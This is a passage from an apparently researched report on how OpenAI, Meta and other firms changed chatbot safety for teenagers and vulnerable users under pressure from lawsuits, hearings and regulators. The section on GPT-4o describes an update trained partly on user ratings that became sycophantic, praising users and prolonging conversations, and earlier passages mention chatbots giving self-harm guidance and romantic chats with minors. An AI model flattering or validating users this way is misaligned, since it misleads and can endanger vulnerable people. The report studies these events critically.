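Two weeks after that post, Matthew Raine testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had opened an inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules a month earlier. Raine attacked the idea that companies should release AI systems and learn from feedback while the stakes are low. He asked for whom the stakes were low, which challenged a central assumption of that approach.

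Hours before the hearing, OpenAI published two posts about teenagers. One set out its plan for age prediction, and the other, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), gave the reasons. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that safety should come before privacy and freedom for teenagers, while adults should have as much freedom as possible within broad limits. To apply different rules to the two groups, OpenAI has to be able to tell them apart.

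The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Senate committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, and a company expecting criticism from a bereaved father has an obvious reason to make its announcement before the hearing. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that a splashy announcement on the eve of a damaging hearing was a common tactic.

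OpenAI's earlier posts also suggest that it timed the announcement of age prediction with the hearing in mind. Neither the post of 26 August nor the 120-day plan of 2 September mentioned age prediction, which first appeared in OpenAI's public plans for teenagers on the morning of the hearing. Engineers may well have been working on it privately before then, and the Raines had asked the court to order age verification three weeks before the hearing. The project itself could therefore be a response to the lawsuit or the company's own idea.

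On 16 September, OpenAI expanded its plan for parental controls to include blackout hours and possible police involvement in rare emergencies. It credited conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers over the previous two weeks. At least some outside pressure therefore affected the design of the controls as well as their date.

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, in its fifth post on the subject in 34 days. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, remarked on the last three posts, which had come within two weeks. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for that date. The next day it launched Sora, a video app with a social feed, and announced that parents could use the new controls to manage it, for instance by turning off direct messages or stopping the feed from scrolling endlessly. Launching Sora without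 parental controls a month after the Raine suit would have been awkward. The lawsuit may explain why OpenAI hurried, and the Sora launch may explain why it finished when it did.

### Age prediction and the argument over motives

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the release of the age-prediction system on 20 January 2026, 126 days after the hearing and 147 days after the Raine suit. The software estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. It restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, depictions of self-harm and some other material for users it classifies as probably under 18. Adults it misclassifies can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. The system reached users in the European Union a few weeks later.

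The timing of this change also had a business reason. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the rollout came as OpenAI prepared to allow adult content on ChatGPT. Age prediction would let the company offer such content to adults with less risk of showing it to children. This is consistent with Altman's argument in September, which was as much about giving adults more freedom as about protecting teenagers. The company might therefore have built the system without any lawsuit, though perhaps later.

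While OpenAI was working on the protection it had promised, the Raines filed an amended complaint on 22 October 2025, alleging that the company had removed suicide-prevention safeguards twice, both times to increase engagement. Their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) described the amendment as a shift in the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that this shift could increase the damages a court awards. The new allegation was also an indirect reply to OpenAI's account of its timing, because if the family is right, OpenAI had removed some of the protection it was now promising to build.

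OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on 25 November, said that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of the conversations and that the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. It also said that OpenAI would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". In December the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Neither side's extracts can show what OpenAI knew or why it acted, but a fuller public record would make it easier to check the complaint's account of how ChatGPT responded.

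The claim of independence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission on 26 August that recent cases had led it to speak sooner. The claim is more believable for the research than for the publicity. OpenAI had worked with physicians on mental health for months before the suit and had published a post on the subject a few weeks earlier.

### Later suits and ChatGPT for Teens

More families sued OpenAI in California in late 2025. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate the cases so that one judge could handle shared legal questions and discovery. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) left out one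 case for the time being, which may explain the difference. He put the cases on hold until a trial judge was in place.

Coordinating the lawsuits could weaken their link to safety changes in the short run, because a hold delays discovery and fewer internal documents come out. Later, it could strengthen that link, since a single set of documents or an early ruling would affect a dozen claims at once.

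OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction also left a gap for adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination. Two concern teenagers, aged 16 and 17, and three concern adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls could not have helped the adults, and age prediction would have helped them only if the software had mistaken them for children.

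OpenAI's main new tool for adults, Trusted Contact, arrived much later. On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI raised the idea of contacting a person chosen by the user. It promised the feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work*, and began releasing it on 7 May 2026, 254 days after the suit. Trusted Contact, also an end-user tool, lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

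Part of the difference in speed has an innocent explanation. Contacting a third party about an adult's private conversations raises harder questions of consent than alerting a parent, and a mistake could expose someone to an abusive partner or relative. But the public debate in September 2025 was about children. The Senate heard from parents, and state officials pressed OpenAI on the same subject. That pressure may have led the company to work on protections for children first.

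The lawsuits continued in 2026. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada sued OpenAI in April, and about three months later the company extended its parental alerts to cover bans for violent activity. Florida sued in June. On 11 June, Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, reported that another parent had sued the company over a child's suicide.

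OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, 357 days after the Raines sued. In its launch post, OpenAI did not mention lawsuits and emphasized learning. It introduced "Study Hours", during which ChatGPT guides students through problems by default, and reminders for teenagers who seem to want a finished answer to their homework.

Some of the safety features were new. OpenAI added a warning before teenagers upload sensitive images and announced alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also tightened its rules for conversations with minors, in which the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. According to ABC7 San Francisco, teenagers would get a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours. The other features were protections that the company had released over the previous year and now brought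 together.

The lag between Florida's suit and the launch, somewhere between seven and eleven weeks, is a poor measure of how fast OpenAI responded, because much of the package already existed and the obvious time to launch a product built around homework is just before the school year. The week before the launch, a prosecutor also charged a Massachusetts teenager with two murders after the teenager had discussed such killings with ChatGPT, but a week is too short for that case to have prompted a launch of this size. The best argument that lawsuits had an effect here is a gradual one, since suits, hearings and state demands had kept teenage safety near the top of the company's agenda for a year.

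Suits continued after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, with 13 complaints filed eight weeks later, in October 2026. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Another is a proposed federal class action over the collection of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers expect the new California suits over personal harm to join the coordinated proceeding. They also report that Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

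The harm alleged in a complaint may have happened months before the filing, so a complaint filed after a safeguard's release doesn't prove that the safeguard failed. The state suits are more awkward for OpenAI because they mainly target its safety claims. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

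### When a regulator can stop the service

The dates follow a different pattern when regulators act, because some can stop a service before any court decides who is at fault. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this twice in early 2023.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that Replika had no real age check and could give children unsuitable replies. Around the same time, users in many countries found that their chatbots now refused erotic role-play. Luka described its new filters as a safety measure. The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but the filters applied worldwide and did not provide the age check that the Garante wanted. In late March, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before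 February. When the Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found that Replika's age checks were still inadequate.

The order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 had a more direct result. The Garante cited a recent data breach, no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and no age check. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most due by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. Italian users now had to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and Europeans could object to the use of their data for training.

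The regulator's demands almost certainly caused those changes. It had written down what it wanted, the company did much of it two days before the deadline, and until then the company could not serve an entire country. The firm deadline led to a quick change, but it also favoured the version that was quickest to make. The age check was only a question that a child could answer falsely, and OpenAI didn't release age prediction until almost three years later.

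By January 2026, users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On the day of the deadline, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.

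The British government called limiting Grok's image tools to paying subscribers insulting to victims, since it turned the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok on its network from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. The new block applied to paying subscribers as well.

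The second restriction evidently didn't take months to build, so X could probably have imposed it on 9 January instead of the weaker measure, or in late December, when complaints first spread. The five days between the two steps are therefore better evidence of reluctance than most of the longer lags in the table, where a company could reasonably say it was still building the feature.

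## What internal documents and staff accounts show companies knew

Enough emails, meeting notes and staff interviews are public to trace what the company knew in three cases: OpenAI's release of a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, Meta's rules on romantic conversations between chatbots and minors, and OpenAI's decision not to call the police about a user who later killed eight people. In each case, employees raised the problem inside the company before the public heard of it, though some warnings were much clearer than others.

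### GPT-4o and the version called HH

OpenAI staff worried about emotionally vulnerable users long before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, traces the concern back to 2020. ChatGPT did not exist yet, but outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model, including Replika. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

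Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about companion chatbots in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

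The 2020 debate is good evidence that OpenAI knew people in crisis would confide in a chatbot and that its model could answer them badly. It is weaker evidence about the 2025 update, because engineers can't tell from a general worry about companion apps which version of a model will flatter people. But there were more specific warnings about flattery. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. By April 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

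OpenAI had also begun to study its users' emotional wellbeing. In May 2024 it demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT that became so flirtatious during a livestream that the company cut the sound. Its safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone. But it did give OpenAI a reason to be careful with the number of people who came back each day or week, a measure its product team had come to rely on.

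In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them. OpenAI had no good way to measure how common such conversations were, because its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Adam Raine's parents allege that the company's software had flagged hundreds of his messages. If so, the team's focus may explain why nobody intervened.

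OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and tested the best few on users. One version, which staff called HH, won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April.

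OpenAI's own account, published a week later, differs on one point. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the company's hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, since the people it employed to judge the model's tone had told it that something was wrong. The two accounts agree about the decision itself. OpenAI said it had weighed the testers' doubts against the good results from users, chosen to launch, and made "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account says who made the final decision.

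The A/B test was also a poor check for sycophancy. In OpenAI's early analysis, one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Combined with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy back. OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether other users liked it. A model that has learned to please people should do well on such a test, so HH's win was weak evidence that the testers were wrong.

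Users noticed the flattery within hours. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday OpenAI decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. No one had sued, and no regulator had intervened. Public ridicule prompted the withdrawal, though the company's own monitoring of the launch also contributed. OpenAI acted quickly because the fault was obvious to anyone who typed a few messages and the engineers had an older model ready.

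That older model, a late-March version that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had posted were too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to a model that was less sycophantic than HH but still had the problem. HH came out two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it cannot have contributed to it, although GG or an earlier version could have.

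OpenAI didn't make the deeper fix until August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told colleagues in June what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users, and GPT-5 came out before the Raines sued. This is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, since retraining a model is slow and hard to show off. But five months had passed since the emails to Altman, and newspapers had begun reporting on users' delusions, so the company was under some outside pressure.

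Heidecke's team estimated how many people were affected only after GPT-5's release. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. But OpenAI already had the conversations and could probably have made a rough estimate in the spring. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

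### Meta's rules on romance and minors

Senator Edward Markey warned Meta about its chatbots before the company faced a scandal over them. In September 2023 he asked Meta to keep minors away from the chatbots and accused it of "rushing out a product prematurely", as Markey (2025) later reminded Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024 and let teenagers use them.

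Some of Meta's safety staff objected. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market a product that let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that such characters sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, who ran global policy, worried that teenagers might use Meta's companions mainly for sexual conversations. In an email he asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

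These messages became public through a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The case did not initially involve chatbots. Meta argued in October 2025 that handing over its chatbot records so close to trial was "entirely infeasible", but the state won access to them at a hearing on 7 November, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The state then quoted employees' messages in a filing that became public on 26 January 2026, which Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes.

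The state alleges that Zuckerberg personally overruled the safety staff. The messages only partly support this. According to one from February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romances with under-18 characters, as Sinha and Davis had asked. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted Meta to stress choice and non-censorship. In March two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use. One said staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

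All of this is second-hand, since the filing quotes nothing Zuckerberg wrote. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said even its chosen documents showed Zuckerberg trying to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Stone has a point about explicit content, but his defense does not cover romantic conversations that are not explicit, and he did not explain the refusal of parental controls.

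Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although the chatbots could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, entitled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist.

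Stone told Reuters that the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. The passages included worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line, though mistakes do get into long documents that many people approve without reading closely. Senior staff had also been arguing about romantic chatbots and minors in early 2024, which makes it hard to believe that the company was unaware of the subject.

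Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. Reuters published its story on 14 August, so the removal came at most two weeks after the inquiry. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, but the passages stayed in place for months afterwards. The Journal had described how the chatbots behaved, which a company can blame on imperfect enforcement, while Reuters had the rule itself and a list of the departments that had approved it.

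Deleting a paragraph takes almost no effort, and it doesn't retrain a model that contractors have already trained under the old rule. Stone acknowledged that Meta had not yet revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta also declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

More substantial restrictions followed over the next five months as pressure grew. A coalition of 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, citing the internal document, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*. Markey repeated his request in September. Meta said it would stop teenagers from discussing self-harm, disordered eating and suicide with its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. In October, Meta previewed controls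 that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. If the employees' messages are accurate, Zuckerberg had rejected similar controls 19 months earlier.

On 23 January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on all its apps worldwide (Reuters, *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally*, 2026). The suspension applied by default to anyone who had given a minor's birthday and to self-declared adults whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. These users could still use the company's general assistant (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*, 2026).

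Meta was due in court in Los Angeles the following week and in New Mexico ten days later, and the employees' messages became public the next Monday. It had known since November that it would have to hand over chatbot records, so it had good reason to expect embarrassing headlines. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) noted at the time that the company made the announcement quietly, as an update to an old blog post. All this is consistent with an anticipatory change.

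A Meta spokesperson gave a different reason, telling The Verge (2026) that the company had been developing a new version of its characters since October and did not want to build the parental controls twice. That is a sensible reason for never adding the controls to the old characters, but it doesn't explain why Meta let teenagers keep talking to those characters for three months and then stopped them just before two trials.

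New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) ended the New Mexico case against Meta. A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading the public, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. Most of the case concerned social media, but the judge also addressed chatbots. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. He found such misuse "reasonably expected" and ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18.

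In the paragraphs on chatbots, the judge did not discuss who at Meta decided what, so the claim about Zuckerberg remains an allegation. The judge did find that Meta had made "significant improvements" to its protections for adolescents during the case, which supports a link between litigation and safety work in general. The judge did not say whether Meta would have made those improvements anyway.

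Meta has kept adding features for parents. Three weeks before the judgment, it introduced alerts to parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with its assistant, according to *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026). OpenAI had offered similar alerts since September 2025, so Meta had a competitor's working example for almost ten months before it introduced its own. In October 2026, Meta began letting parents see which topics their teenagers raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

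### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some saw signs of imminent risk to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it because they concluded that the conversations didn't meet what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on earlier Wall Street Journal reporting.

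OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police released her name.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting, but the public learned of the staff debate from the Journal. Canadian ministers then summoned the company's executives to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, and 16 days after the shooting, its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, sent the ministers a list of commitments. She wrote that they were a response to both the shooting and the meeting. O'Leary (2026) promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, which the ministers had asked for, and better detection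 of banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI would also direct distressed users to local sources of help and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect violations.

By O'Leary's account, the most important change came before the shooting. Reviewers had previously been reluctant to refer a case unless the user discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said OpenAI had made these criteria more flexible "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, and that under the new criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June. If she is right, press accounts that present the lower threshold as a result of the scandal are mistaken. She did not give an exact date, and no one outside the company has been able to confirm the sequence.

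When OpenAI adopted the new criteria, it had a record of people it had banned for violent conversations under the old ones. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any review of those cases, which might have turned up the Tumbler Ridge account in time to report it. Companies usually apply a better safety rule only to new cases because that is cheaper, but in this case staff had already read the conversations and some had recommended a referral.

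Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, according to a judge who has seen the conversations. OpenAI's later alerts to parents about bans for violent activity therefore seem designed for a case like hers, but they would have reached her mother only if the two had linked their accounts.

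### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI had legitimate reasons not to call the police about every frightening conversation. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many would stop if they thought the police might read them. Some frightening conversations come from novelists writing about shootings, or from people with obsessive disorders describing violent thoughts that horrify them and that they would never act on. A visit from armed police can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

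If very few users are planning attacks, even accurate software will mostly flag harmless people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of them, or 800 people, was planning an attack, and that OpenAI's software caught them all but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 800,000 harmless users, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, OpenAI would send the police about 8,800 reports, and about 8,000 of them would concern people who were not planning an attack.

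Police forces have complained that technology companies send them too many reports. In the New Mexico case, Jonathan Talley, who commands the state unit that investigates internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation were "junk tips". About 75% of them required a warrant before officers could look at the contents, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered the company to have a person check certain reports before sending them.

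These arguments are strong against automatic reporting but weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, where people had already reviewed the conversations and some had recommended a referral. The local police also knew things that OpenAI didn't. Officers had been to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). Conversations that looked ambiguous to a reviewer in California might have alarmed an officer who knew her. The police might also have filed a report without acting on it, and nobody can now say whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

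A company's own interests also favour a high threshold for reporting users. A user whom OpenAI wrongly reports will know whom to blame and may sue or go to the press. If OpenAI stays silent, the victims of an attack may never learn that it had a warning, and Canadian law did not require it to report. On the liability model, a company would therefore report too rarely even if it had no concern for privacy. OpenAI's stated reasons don't show whether it acted from principle or self-interest.

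### How leaks, lawsuits and hindsight distort the record

New Mexico's lawyers chose the Meta messages to win a case. The Times relied partly on employees who spoke with OpenAI's approval and partly on others who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The approved employees have a reason to make the company look conscientious, and the anonymous ones may include people who lost an internal argument and still resent it. Readers can be fairly confident in the points on which both groups agree, such as the decision to release HH.

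A more serious distortion is that warnings usually become public only when a company ignored them and something went wrong. Suppose a safety team raises a hundred concerns in a year and executives act on ninety. Of the ten they reject, eight turn out to be harmless, and reporters and plaintiffs hear only about the other two. The cases here show that companies sometimes went ahead despite a warning, but not how often. A company that ignored most warnings could leave much the same public record as one that heeded nearly all of them.

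Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who knows what happened to HH will read "felt off" as an alarm, but testers may well say that about many versions that turn out fine. To judge the Tumbler Ridge decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's staff debated that summer and how many of those users never hurt anyone. Hindsight affects messages from the time less than later interviews. Clegg predicted a backlash in writing before it came. Krueger said in 2025 that harm "was foreseen", but she was describing tests and memos from five years earlier.

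The record is still growing, sometimes over OpenAI's objections. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits. Eby blamed OpenAI for the suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Continued litigation may make public many internal documents that a settlement would probably have kept private, as the settlement in the Garcia case did.

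On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the conversations sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help the public judge how alarming they looked to the people who reviewed them. The order does not cover the messages in which those people argued about calling the police, which would reveal more about why OpenAI stayed silent.

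## Studies that count safety changes and responses to incidents

Detailed records exist for only a few cases, so they can't show how often companies change their products after outside pressure. Some researchers have tried to measure this by listing the safety changes that companies announce and looking for clusters. Others start from databases of AI incidents and record what companies, courts and regulators did afterwards. Both approaches depend on what companies and journalists make public, which affects nearly every number they produce.

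### Child-safety changes and the peak of 2021

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced on their websites between 2017 and 2024 to protect children's privacy or safety. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it for a research centre that the London School of Economics (LSE) runs with the 5Rights Foundation. 5Rights campaigns for stronger rules on children's technology.

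Wood sorted the 128 changes by how they protect a child. Sixty-three were default protections, 37 were tools that someone had to switch on, 21 gave information and seven offered support, such as ways to report abuse. He also counted 56 changes that addressed harmful content, 16 that addressed harmful contact and only four that addressed children's own conduct. Meta announced 61 of the 128, nearly half.

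The busiest year was 2021, with 42 changes, compared with an average of about a dozen a year in the other years. The UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code took effect that September. It requires online services that children are likely to use to apply high-privacy settings by default. Wood concluded that legislation and regulation were driving many changes. He added that companies often act before a coming law takes effect, either to argue that they can regulate themselves or to influence what the law will require. On that account, companies made many of the 42 changes in anticipation of new rules.

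Some of Instagram's safety changes in 2021 had other possible causes besides the code, though. In July, Instagram announced that accounts for under-16s would be private by default. This was weeks before the code took effect, which fits Wood's explanation well. Then Frances Haugen leaked Meta's internal research, state attorneys general began investigating, and Congress held hearings. On 7 December, Instagram announced more safety features for teenagers, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, was due to testify before a Senate subcommittee.

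Michigan Public's *Instagram unveils new teen safety tools ahead of Senate hearing* shows that the features in that batch were at very different stages. A default limit on who could tag under-16s and a reminder to take a break began at once, though Instagram had already announced the reminder in October. A tool for deleting old posts in bulk would come in January. Starting in March, parents would be able to see how long their children spent on the app, but only if the teenager opted in. Instagram was still testing "nudges" away from repetitive content and hadn't decided whether to release them widely. Vaishnavi J, who later commented on OpenAI's run of posts about teenagers, explained the features to reporters as Instagram's head of safety and wellbeing. Senator Marsha Blackburn said the company was trying to shift attention from its mistakes.

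A researcher could count that announcement as one change or as eight, and could date the parental tools to 2021, when Instagram announced them, or to 2022, when they were due. An annual total also combines July's private accounts, which a British law could explain, with December's tools, which probably had more to do with American politics. The hearings and the leak may therefore explain some of the peak.

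Meta launched another package, Teen Accounts on Instagram, on 17 September 2024, a day before a House committee vote on the Kids Online Safety Act. Teen Accounts made teenagers' accounts private by default and required under-16s to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. The committee's schedule could explain the launch date, but not the project itself, which must have taken months. The bill is a more plausible influence on the project because it had been before Congress since 2022.

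### From default protections to tools

5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) summarises Wood's second count, which covers 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, and lists 108 changes from 2024 to 2026. The first count listed 128, but it followed four large companies for about seven years, while the second followed many smaller services for about two, so the lower total doesn't mean that changes slowed.

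At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, end-user tools had become the largest category of change, and parental controls were the most common of these tools. Default protections had made up about half of the earlier total. On the other platforms, default protections were still the most common kind of change, partly because so many services had introduced age assurance. Of the 70 platforms, 46 used at least one method of age assurance, according to Posos Devrani's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026). The quality of these methods varied a good deal, and LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) reports that 11 platforms still relied entirely on users stating their own age.

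The shift at the four largest companies could mean they are now avoiding harder changes. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* takes this view, arguing that optional tools leave risky but profitable default practices unchanged. Posos Devrani, a communication scholar in Istanbul, suggests that these companies had already built most of their default protections and moved on to features that are easier to announce and harder to verify.

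A count of safety changes can't show on its own whether a company is avoiding defaults, because it includes only additions. A company that made teenagers' accounts private by default in 2021 can't add that default again in 2025, so the share of defaults among its new changes may fall even if it withdraws nothing. To show that the company was avoiding defaults, a researcher would need a list of the risky settings it had left on, such as video autoplay, and evidence that it could have turned them off.

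OpenAI has gone in the other direction, from parental controls in 2025 to default protections such as age prediction in 2026. A newer company may start with whatever it can build quickly. If so, comparing OpenAI's mix of changes with Meta's over the same two years would mainly show that the companies were at different stages.

### AI companies in the second count

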